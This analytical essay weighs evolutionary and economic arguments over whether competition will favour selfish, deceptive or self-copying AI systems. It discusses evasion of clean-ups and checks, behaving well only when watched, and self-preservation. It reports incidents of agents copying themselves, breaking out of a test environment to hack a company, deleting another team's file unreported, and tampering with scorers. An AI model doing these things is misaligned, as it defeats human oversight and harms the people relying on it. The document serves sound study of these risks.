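Animals give mixed evidence about *k*. *On human self-domestication, psychiatry, and eugenics* reports that Charles Darwin thought domesticated animals had smaller brains than their wild ancestors, so livestock offer little precedent for breeding a species to be as intelligent as its breeder. But he also thought they were easier to teach, which suggests that some mental abilities can increase along with control. Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample, since they now far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control. But their ability is narrow, and playing chess doesn't train a program to deceive people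 or break into computers.

Developers could select for controllability as well as ability. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, doubt this would be enough. They argue that more controllable systems tend to be less useful, and that testers judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare disasters easy to miss. For example, ten thousand random tests have a 99% chance of missing a failure that happens once in a million uses.

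Animals have also escaped human control without becoming more intelligent. *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* notes that feral dogs, cats and pigs are thriving around the world. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes a similar point about the rabies virus, which has no intelligence yet manipulates the mammals it infects. These examples make the danger look nearer, because an AI system might not need to outthink people to harm them. They also weaken the idea that control depends mainly on an intelligence gap. But rabies has never come close to deciding humanity's future, so a system could do great harm without replacing us.

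### Containment as a selective pressure

Imperfect control can also make escape more likely, just as heavy use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million unauthorised copies of an AI system, of which 1,000 are good at hiding. A clean-up that destroys 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones leaves 9,990 ordinary copies and 500 evasive ones, raising the evasive share from 0.1% to almost 5%. A second clean-up with the same success rates leaves about 100 ordinary copies and 250 evasive ones, so most of the remaining copies are good at hiding.

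The clean-ups have still destroyed more than 99.9% of the copies. Most of the survivors are evasive, but this hardly matters unless they can multiply. If they multiply before anyone finds a better way to detect them, the new population will be much harder to remove than the original. Müller and colleagues therefore want humans to have complete control over the reproduction of AI systems.

### A major transition?

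Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could become a major evolutionary transition. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) describes such a transition as one in which reproducing entities combine into larger wholes that themselves reproduce and evolve. For example, single cells gave rise to animals and plants. Intellect Interviews' *Major Transitions in Evolution* lists transitions from the first primitive cells to societies with language.

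Müller and colleagues see early signs of a transition in AI, including the growing complexity of systems, new ways for models to inherit traits, and teams of agents that act as one unit. They acknowledge that AI systems still depend on people to maintain them, and that restrictions on their use still limit open-ended evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) objects that similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so these changes do not yet show that a major transition is under way.

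*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored from the appearance of a new, higher-level unit of selection. A team of agents that works well together would become such a unit only if whole teams produced new teams that resembled them and some teams multiplied faster than others.

Szathmáry warns that a transition could end with AI replacing humans, or at least dominating them. But even a real transition would not have to end that way, since single-celled organisms still live almost everywhere, long after animals and plants evolved from them.

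### Observation, inference and conjecture

The two arguments combine observations with claims that nobody has yet been able to test:

| Step | Status | Basis or gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates | Observed | Humans still do most of the selecting |
| Firms delegate more work to AI | Observed | Handing over control of whole firms or armies is a forecast |
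| Freely copying programs evolve parasites and cheats | Observed in digital organisms | Applying this to modern AI is an inference |
| Competition makes AI systems more selfish | Inferred from biology | Job displacement has more support than deception or power-seeking |
| Kinship and reciprocity will not protect humans | Inferred from biology | Assumes that AI systems no longer need people |
| Selecting for ability weakens control | Conjecture | The contrast with livestock does not show that *k* is negative |
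| AI becomes a major transition and replaces humans | Conjecture | Earlier transitions did not always remove older forms of life |

Müller and colleagues wrote in an April paper that no known agent could fully replicate itself. By July, their reply to Boudry cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they had exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Self-copying removes one obstacle to an ecosystem setting, but the copies would also have to find computers to run on, avoid deletion for many generations, and pass on differences that affect how fast they spread.

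## Does human control over which AIs are copied change the outcome?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, and that AI systems competing freely in the wild would be a grave danger. But they deny that competition between companies is like this. They argue that as long as people choose which systems to copy, the systems that spread will have the traits people want, and hardly anyone wants an AI that lies to its owner or seizes power.

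### More and less Darwinian processes

Their argument relies on a graded scale that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009. As O'Connor (2012) explains in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, short definitions of natural selection are meant both to cover every case and to describe a clear mechanism, but none does both well. Godfrey-Smith instead places populations along several dimensions. Populations that score high on all of them are paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures. Others are marginal, such as most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but do not mutate.

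*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) discusses what happens when a population scores low. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of where commercial AI falls.

| Dimension | Effect of a low score | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | Useful traits disappear as fast as they build up | Near-perfect for copies of one model, looser between a model and its successor |
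| Amount of variation | Selection has little to work on | High |
| Competition within the population | One member's success costs the others nothing | High |
| Smoothness (small changes have small effects) | The population gets stuck on poor designs | Uncertain |
| Dependence of success on a member's own traits | Luck or location decides who multiplies | Mixed, since price and distribution deals also matter |

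Populations can move along these dimensions. The cells of an animal's body descend from free-living cells that competed with each other. A liver cell now leaves no descendants in the next generation of animals, however vigorous it is, because only eggs and sperm do. Godfrey-Smith calls this change "de-Darwinizing", and cancer partly reverses it.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from a paradigm case of natural selection, partly because designs change in large steps and firms borrow from one another. Engineers can make such large changes because they have some idea in advance of what a change will do, just as aircraft designers can rely on aerodynamics.

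Neither difference offers much comfort. Borrowing helps bacteria resist antibiotics, and a leap could reach a dangerous design sooner than small steps would.

The argument therefore depends mostly on direction by intelligent agents, which was not on Godfrey-Smith's list, though he called the list "obviously incomplete". Dogs are gentler than wolves because of who does the selecting. The original scale cannot explain this difference, since a dog breeder's kennel would score high on every dimension in the table.

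People can direct both the variation and the selection, and Boudry and Friederich think that directing the selection matters more. Plant breeders sometimes use radiation to cause random mutations, then keep the plants they like. The crop ends up with the traits the breeders wanted even though they didn't direct the mutations.

The scale also doesn't measure how Darwinian AI is. O'Connor points out that two populations could face landscapes with the same average smoothness and yet evolve quite differently, if one landscape is moderately smooth everywhere and the other is half flat and half rugged. Godfrey-Smith accepts that scores may have to be as coarse as "high" and "low", so calling AI "far from the paradigm" is a judgement that people can reasonably dispute.

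### Dogs and their breeders

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks changes what he means by natural selection partway through his argument. He starts with Lewontin's definition, which includes breeding, but his conclusion that AI systems will become selfish follows only if selection is blind. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that this difference is crucial to which traits spread.

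Dogs are the main example. Dogs differ in temperament, pass it on to their puppies, and leave more or fewer descendants because of it. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding. This selection is as ruthless as anything in the wild, yet most of the animals it has produced are meek and friendly, so harsh competition doesn't have to favor aggression.

Boudry and Friederich call an AI system domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and they warn that a domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs for aggression, and breeds such as the American Bully XL can endanger even their owners. An army that kept only its most lethal AI systems would have domesticated them in this sense.

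This warning limits how reassuring the dog example can be about succession. The example is a good reply to the claim that competition favours deception and power-seeking, but not to the claim that it favours systems that displace people, because some of the people who select AIs want that displacement. An employer who wants to cut the payroll will choose the system that replaces the most staff, and that system can be perfectly obedient.

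Control over reproduction also comes in degrees. Boudry and Friederich say that many people regard house cats as only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) argues that domestic species arose from a range of relationships, not only human control. AI models with published weights are somewhat like cats, since the developer decides what goes into the official version but other people make their own versions.

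### How much detection is enough?

The earlier example with two types of AI system can include a breeder. Type B again starts with one copy in ten and multiplies 5% faster than type A. Suppose that buyers object to type B, and that in each round they detect and remove a share *d* of its copies. Relative to type A, type B then grows in each round by a factor of:

1.05 × (1 − *d*)

Type B declines when this factor is below 1, which happens when *d* exceeds 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%.

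| Share of type B removed each round | Growth relative to type A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.050 | Majority after 46 rounds |
| 2% | 1.029 | Majority after 77 rounds |
| 4% | 1.008 | Majority after 276 rounds |
| 10% | 0.945 | Less than 1% of copies after 46 rounds |

Buyers can therefore reverse the outcome even if they miss more than nine-tenths of the type B copies each round. This supports Boudry and Friederich's argument, as long as type B's advantage is small. If type B multiplied twice as fast as type A, buyers would have to remove more than half of its copies every round.

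Buyers also have to tell the types apart. If they wrongly remove 2% of type A in each round, the threshold for *d* rises from 4.8% to 6.7%. If they remove equal shares of both types, type B spreads as fast as it would with no checks.

The result changes again if some type B copies are harder to recognise. Suppose one type B copy in a hundred hides well and passes this trait on, and buyers remove 10% of the ordinary type B copies each round but only 1% of the hidden ones. Type B falls from 10% of all copies to about 1.4% in fifty rounds, so the checks seem to be working. But the hidden copies have been gaining about 4% a round on type A, and they make up a majority by round 176. The same process occurred in the earlier example of clean-ups, but here people do all the copying. To prevent it, buyers would have to improve their checks while the problem still seems solved.

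### Systems that breeders cannot see into

Developers understand little of how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour. Boudry and Friederich reply that people bred animals and crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA and mostly got what they wanted, though some new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich conclude that this lack of understanding makes breeding riskier but doesn't turn it into the kind of blind selection that favours selfishness.

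That conclusion is correct but incomplete. Failing to understand AI systems does not give selfish ones an advantage, but it does make them harder to detect, which lowers *d*. Breeders could also learn from their mistakes because the mistakes were small. For example, growers who found that a potato made people ill could stop planting it. Developers can likewise learn from AI failures that are limited and easy to notice, but not from one that stays hidden until it does irreversible damage.

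### Systems that know how people judge them

An advanced AI system might have what researchers call situational awareness, which includes knowing what it is and how its developers trained it. Unlike a dog at a dog show, such a system could work out which behaviour would lead people to keep it. It could then behave well only while they were watching.

Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system with this knowledge would try to subvert its own domestication. But they argue that it would be circular to explain the origin of selfishness by deception, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. A properly Darwinian explanation would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, without designers ever noticing and selecting effectively against the change. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

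Concealment can evolve without any selfish motive, as it has in weeds. Rice farmers in Asia traditionally weeded by hand and pulled up whatever stood out. WashU's *Hiding in plain sight* reports genomic evidence that this weeding helped barnyard grass as it spread from the Yangtze region about a thousand years ago. The grass came to look like rice, and it is now one of the world's worst agricultural weeds. False flax, another weed, resembles cultivated flax in appearance, seed size and ripening time, according to *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science*.

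The weeds that looked most like the crop survived weeding and left more seed, so the resemblance spread without any intent to deceive. Deceptive behaviour can spread among AI systems in the same way if some are harder to catch than others, they pass that trait on, and checks miss some of them. The comparison is imperfect because a weed such as barnyard grass reproduces without the farmer's help, whereas a commercial AI system is copied only if somebody wants it.

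Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception without intent. But he says that deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and that laboratories currently retrain models that behave deceptively. His reply depends on how much deception the laboratories detect.

Training could also produce deception, even without competition between whole systems. It repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to raise its score. If the people or programs that assign the scores cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the model can learn to give convincing answers even when they are wrong. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because they involve no gradual build-up of selfishness across generations. They admit that it would be "a small consolation" if a catastrophe turned out not to be caused by natural selection.

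Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that training produces only the appearance of deception. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of liars, so they write lies where a story calls for them, just as they declare undying love in a romance. A moth with deceptive markings has no intentions either, but its genes spread if the markings work. Boudry argues that a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

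Human control over which AIs are copied can still favor undesirable traits. Developers use test results to decide which models to release, so a model that misleads its testers can be released more widely. Users may also keep using an assistant because it flatters them.

Even so, the distinction between imitation and a lasting goal matters for forecasting. A model that produces lies only in certain kinds of story is easier to manage than one that pursues the same hidden aim everywhere. But a bank whose AI agent misreports a transfer loses the money either way, and Boudry concedes that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

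Another possible source of deception is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself, since even a machine meant to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off. Such a system might hide its plans without valuing its survival for its own sake, so the charge of circularity would not apply. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside in their paper. Boudry considers it weak, but he reports that Friederich still worries about dangers that do not come from evolution.

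### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks in an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and he could not see why a verbal argument would justify that figure when biology and economics are full of formal models. He asked for a model with two simple assumptions.

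Cowen assumed that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. Most people do not want ruthless assistants, just as they do not try to hire ruthless employees. He also assumed that people can make principal-agent contracts with AI systems, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work that the principal may be unable to observe fully. He suggested that if AI systems don't mind risk, the contract might achieve the best possible result. If they dislike risk, they will work less than they should, but often still a fair amount. If they do nothing useful, people may stop investing in them.

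The assumption about pleasing people is sound for now, and Hendrycks gives it too little attention. But a system can please its users either because it is good for them or because they cannot see what is wrong with it. The detection calculation accounts for this problem crudely, but it takes both the 5% advantage and the detection rate as given. A model of the kind Cowen wanted would derive both from what buyers value and what they can observe.

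Contracts are a weaker safeguard. Under the standard contract for an agent indifferent to risk, the agent pays a fixed fee and keeps everything it earns above that, so it works as hard as an owner would. Giving an AI system this contract would mean letting it accumulate money. Also, a contract restrains an agent only if the agent cares about the payment and someone can enforce the terms.

### The exchange in PNAS

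In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a warning about evolvable AI in the journal PNAS, in which they also criticised Boudry and Friederich. Boudry answered in May with a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and then with a short commentary in PNAS. Müller and colleagues replied there in July. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree mainly about how close it is.

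The first disagreement is over whether selection by many different people still counts as breeding. Müller and colleagues argued in April that when anyone can copy and alter a model, the process looks less like breeding and more like ecology, because later users can breed out the docility that the original firm selected for. Boudry replies that thousands of people with different wishes also bred medieval crops and dogs, and that this variety makes a single selfish type less likely to win everywhere. When people breed harmful systems, he says, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes.

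Humans choose which AIs are copied, so the selection is not blind. But variety protects people only where the people choosing want different things, and nearly all firms want lower costs. A product can also spread because of a trait that harms its buyers, as cigarettes did, even with humans in charge throughout.

Boudry concedes to Müller and colleagues that testing only the outward behaviour of AI systems carries some risk, but he replies that breeders worked this way until recently.

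They disagree more sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that this leverage could help the systems gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. In this account, deception precedes uncontrolled evolution, which avoids the circularity that Boudry and Friederich identify. Boudry replies that language models have no interests for their apparent deception to serve. That does not fully answer the argument, because a mistake or a habit learned in training could also start the copying.

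Müller and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems did not evolve their ability to copy themselves, but say that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

Another disagreement concerns the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues conclude that policy should address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that this ignores the harm caution can do. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more of them. Still, he is open to a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The dispute therefore matters most for more burdensome measures, such as complete central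 control over the copying of AI systems.

In April, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had long evolved in wild animals, while people have domesticated AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that the routes by which animal diseases reach humans were already known, and that stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route, since many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza. He adds that it will be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems might cause trouble. If he is right, the case for waiting until the danger is clearer is weaker.

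### Going feral

AI systems would become feral if they copied themselves without human supervision. Boudry thinks this will probably happen at some point, through accident or malice. Farming offers some evidence about how well people control what they breed. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) reports that genes from 23 of the 25 most important domesticated plants have turned up in wild populations. Przewalski's horses, which many people regarded as the last truly wild horses, descend from domesticated ones.

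Gering and colleagues also find that going feral does not simply reverse domestication. *Diverse genetic mechanisms underlie worldwide convergent rice feralization* compared the genomes of 524 samples of weedy rice, which has evolved from cultivated rice many times. Most of the genetic regions involved in adapting to life as a weed were not the ones farmers had changed by selection. If AI is similar, a feral system might keep the polite manner its developers gave it but change in ways they never thought to check. Some bred traits may even help in the wild. Gering and colleagues suspect this is often true of fast growth, which farmers select for.

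Boudry does not think feral AI would end the world. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research are less confident, because AI systems and people rely on some of the same resources, and an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert what people need to survive.

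Boudry acknowledges that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, which is an awkward precedent for his view. He treats it as an exception, a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and much less intelligent ones, and expects domesticated AI systems to defend us against feral ones. But people who fear very capable AI have that kind of contest in mind. His defence would also make human safety depend on the loyalty of the domesticated systems.

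Rana and Singh propose asking "Can this system become a lineage?" to judge how close a system is to becoming feral. They would check whether it can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one copy to the next, and whether it can alter them. They would also check what rewards or pressures determine which versions last, and how much access the system has to computers and other tools. An agent that rewrites its own instructions but cannot start a copy would meet only some of these criteria, and a single change to its permissions could alter the result.

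## Which traits do markets reward?

Commercial AI systems spread mainly because people buy and use them, so which systems spread depends on what markets reward. Economic models only partly support the assumption, common among economists, that markets reward good decisions. Markets also reward luck and saving, and they can reward harmful products if buyers don't notice the harm or if it falls on other people.

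### Survival without foresight

Textbook economics assumes that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that firms cannot do this when they do not know what their decisions will lead to. He proposed that the market instead keeps the firms that make a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and eliminates those that make losses. A firm needs only to do better than its actual rivals, "even if all the competitors loaf".

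Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still driving. They were lucky, though they look far-sighted. If the petrol were moved to another road, traffic would shift there even though no driver had changed route.

Luck can be mistaken for skill for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, by Alchian's figures, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a firm's long survival is weak evidence that its methods are good, and a few profitable years with AI agents are even weaker evidence.

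Firms copy successful rivals, and Alchian treated this imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. But firms often can't tell which of a rival's habits caused its success. If the most profitable firms in an industry all let AI systems control their budgets, others may do the same even if the profits came from something else.

Another of his examples is about whether competition displaces people. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says they will not adjust their workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm comes to use less labour.

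The same could happen with AI. Imagine an industry in which half of all sales come from firms with ten workers per million dollars of sales, and half from firms that use AI heavily and have four. If the firms that use AI heavily grow 5% a year faster, they will have about 73% of sales after twenty years. The industry's average will have fallen from seven workers per million dollars to 5.6 without any firm changing its methods, so a survey of managers' plans would not show the change.

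### Inherited routines

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed a formal theory along these lines in 1982. In their theory, firms inherit routines, such as settled ways of setting prices or hiring staff. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) compares routines to genes, but notes that they operate within rules that people have designed.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes Nelson and Winter's model, in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, so those that maximise profit grow fastest and eventually dominate. The model assumes fixed prices and gives every firm the same technology. Nelson and Winter knew that market conditions might change how routines rank by profit.

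Lawrence Blume and David Easley, economists at Cornell University, showed in 2002 that once prices respond to what firms do, a routine's profitability depends on how many others use it, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. For example, an AI system that helps the first shop that adopts it undercut its neighbours may add very little profit once every shop has it. An early advantage is therefore a poor guide to which AI systems will eventually dominate.

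Maximising profit can shorten a firm's life. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which owners maximise the expected value of their dividends. These owners leave only a limited reserve in the firm, and eventually a run of losses uses it up. Firms whose owners take less out are more likely to last.

### Patience against accuracy

Saving matters among investors too. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) models a market in which one of several outcomes occurs each period, with fixed probabilities. The market is complete, which means that for every outcome, investors can buy a security that pays out only when that outcome occurs. Investors never revise their beliefs about the probabilities.

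Each investor has a survival index:

survival index = log β − KL(*p*‖*q*)

Here β is patience, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for investors who care more about the future. The true probabilities are *p*, and the investor's beliefs are *q*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p*‖*q*), measures how wrong the beliefs are. It is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes, which is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise.

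If an investor's index is below the highest in the market, their consumption eventually shrinks towards zero. Attitudes to risk make no difference to this.

In the simplest case, an investor values every doubling of consumption equally. They spend a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period and divide the rest among the securities in proportion to their beliefs, so someone who thinks an outcome has a 60% chance puts 60% of the reinvested money on it.

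Suppose there are two outcomes, and the first has a true probability of 0.6. One investor knows this but has a patience of only 0.95, and so spends 5% of their wealth each period. The other wrongly believes that the probability is 0.5, but has a patience of 0.99 and spends only 1%. The second investor's error costs, in natural logarithms:

0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020 per period

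The second investor's extra patience gains:

log(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.041 per period

| | Accurate investor | Patient investor |
|---|---|---|
| Patience, β | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Belief about the first outcome | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| log β | −0.051 | −0.010 |
| Cost of error | 0 | 0.020 |
| Survival index | −0.051 | −0.030 |

The patient investor's log wealth therefore grows by about 0.021 more per period than the accurate investor's. If they start with equal wealth, the patient investor will typically have about eight times as much after 100 periods. The accurate investor has about a 13% chance of being ahead by luck then, but this chance shrinks towards zero over time. The patient investor could believe that the probability was as low as 0.46 and still win in the long run.

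In this kind of market, the price of a security is an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by how much each invests. The price of the first security starts near 0.55 and drifts towards 0.5, so prices become less accurate as the market selects between the two investors. If both were equally patient, the accurate one would win and the price would approach 0.6.

An AI system that managed its own money would not need to spend any on food, housing or retirement. It could reinvest almost everything, so under this model its wealth would grow faster than that of human investors even if its forecasts were slightly worse. But it would have to keep its returns instead of paying them to human owners, and present law does not let software own property. If the model is right, changing the law to allow this would matter a great deal.

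### When accuracy does not pay

The survival index applies only to complete markets, where investors can trade on every outcome. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that it can fail in incomplete ones. Suppose some investors are far too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Better-informed investors may sensibly respond by spending more now and saving less. Their wealth then shrinks, and the optimists come to dominate the market. The index also depends on the economy's total resources staying within fixed limits, and it may fail if they grow too quickly, as they do in some forecasts about AI.

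Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody could collect on a bet that AI will wipe out humanity, so an investor who correctly predicted this could not profit from the bet.

In a complete market, accuracy can also take a long time to make an investor richer than others. Suppose each year has a 1% chance of disaster. A careful investor puts 1% of their money on the security that pays out after a disaster. An equally patient but careless investor puts nothing on it, and so loses everything when a disaster comes. Until then, the careless investor gains about 1% a year on the careful one. There is about a 60% chance of no disaster in the first fifty years, in which case the careless investor is about 65% richer at the end of them.

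Markets eventually punish carelessness, but they may reward it for decades first. Firms that skip precautions against a rare AI disaster could grow at the expense of firms that take them. If nobody recovered from the disaster, the market's correction would come too late to help.

### Why flying became safer

Product markets can correct carelessness sooner if people notice failures and penalize the seller. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as dangerous technologies that became safer in competitive economies.

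Aviation is the better example because a plane crash is almost impossible to hide, and investigators publish its causes. Passengers can then avoid the airline, regulators can ground the aircraft, and bereaved families can sue. Manufacturers therefore have strong commercial reasons to prevent crashes.

But Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much this depends on what others can see. To compete with a more efficient Airbus model, Boeing chose to update an old design. It added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and did not at first tell pilots that the software existed. While this shortcut stayed hidden, the market rewarded it with orders for thousands of planes. Regulators grounded the model worldwide only after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars.

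Nuclear power is weaker evidence that competition itself improves safety, because households cannot tell which reactor produced their electricity. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. An accident at any plant could turn the public against all operators, so each had a reason to care about its rivals' safety. The industry became safer mainly because of this cooperation and the stricter rules that regulators imposed.

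AI only partly meets the conditions that worked in aviation. Some failures are obvious, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund, but others are hard even for specialists to find. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in its tests. The model reads the full record of each system's reasoning and actions but may still miss cases, so the institute treats its counts as lower bounds. An ordinary buyer who looks only at the finished work will miss more.

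Responsibility is also harder to trace for AI models than for airliners, which all have registration numbers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can alter it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. Regulators could ground every 737 MAX, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of firms have already copied. Models that run only on their developer's computers are more like aircraft, because the developer can withdraw them.

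An AI system may also harm someone other than the person who chose it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which one team told an AI agent to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

### What companies choose

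As part of a joint investigation, the Republican chairs of the US House committees on homeland security and on China's Communist Party reported in November that American firms were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 each to run.

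Neither company had paid the developers anything. A model can gain millions of users without a single sale, which complicates the idea that profit decides which AI systems spread. The committees also say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state investment funds and subsidised computing help them bear. On Alchian's account these firms should be disappearing, but their models are spreading because governments and investors can select on grounds other than profit.

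The chairs compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a security expert who expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

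The Huawei case is good evidence that a warning alone may not change what buyers do. The carriers would have paid the full price of safer equipment, while any harm from spying would have fallen largely on the country. The evidence on AI is weaker, because the committees wanted to promote American models and drew on three companies that already used Chinese ones, who may not represent buyers in general. Airbnb is also not ignoring every danger. Whatever its reasons, it runs its models on servers in the United States, which the committees accept greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

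Firms can be slow to replace a model once they have adopted it. DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one that it had built into a larger system. Hendrycks predicted that such entanglement would help AI systems persist. In DoorDash's case, it would help keep a model in use that the firm first chose for other reasons, and a cheap model could become expensive before the firm was able to replace it.

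These firms were choosing between AI models, so this evidence doesn't show that they prefer AI to people. But a firm that picks a model mainly because it is cheap will probably also judge its staff mainly on cost.

### Do buyers avoid AI systems that cheat?

AI systems differ widely in how often they cheat. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures this with 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the program that scores its work, or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. Of the twenty models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

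Knowing who developed a model gives only a rough idea of how often it cheats. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, but among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A buyer who switched between Google's models to save money could therefore get an agent that cheats at a very different rate.

Developers may be responding to visible failures, as aircraft makers do. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). Four months later OpenAI had the model with the lowest cheating rate. The timing fits this explanation, but OpenAI might have reduced cheating anyway.

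These rates vary between models, but variation is only one of Lewontin's conditions. For the market to select against cheating, models would also have to gain more users because they cheat less. The tracker is too new to have had a visible effect on sales, though buyers might already have noticed models cheating on work they gave them.

The two sets of evidence from late 2026 overlap on Chinese open-weight models. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia and from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst cheaters, and the House investigation found firms turning to Chinese open-weight models. This overlap does not show that buyers don't mind cheating. The Airbnb models that IANS names come from Alibaba, and summarising a phone call offers fewer chances to cheat than managing a company's files. The two worst models in the test were also closed ones, from Google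 and SpaceXAI.

A better test would compare how much work the same firms gave each model before and after its cheating rate became public, among models of similar price and ability. If firms moved work away from the models that cheat most, that would be evidence of selection against cheating. Such selection would matter beyond the tasks themselves, because cheating may be correlated with worse behaviour. Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

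A simple calculation shows why buyers might not respond even if they dislike cheating. Suppose that model A cheats on 1% of tasks and model B on 19%, that each case of cheating does $20 of damage, and that B costs $1 less per task. B's extra cheating does 0.18 × $20 = $3.60 of damage per task, so the world would be better off if everyone bought A. But a buyer who wants to save money counts only the share *v* of the damage that they both notice and have to pay for. They choose A only if:

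*v* × $3.60 > $1

A wins the market only if *v*, the share of the damage that buyers notice and pay for, is above about 28%. At 25%, B wins, although nobody wanted an AI that cheats. If published tests or the threat of lawsuits raised *v* to 30%, A would win without any change to either model.

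## What happened when AI agents were put under selection?

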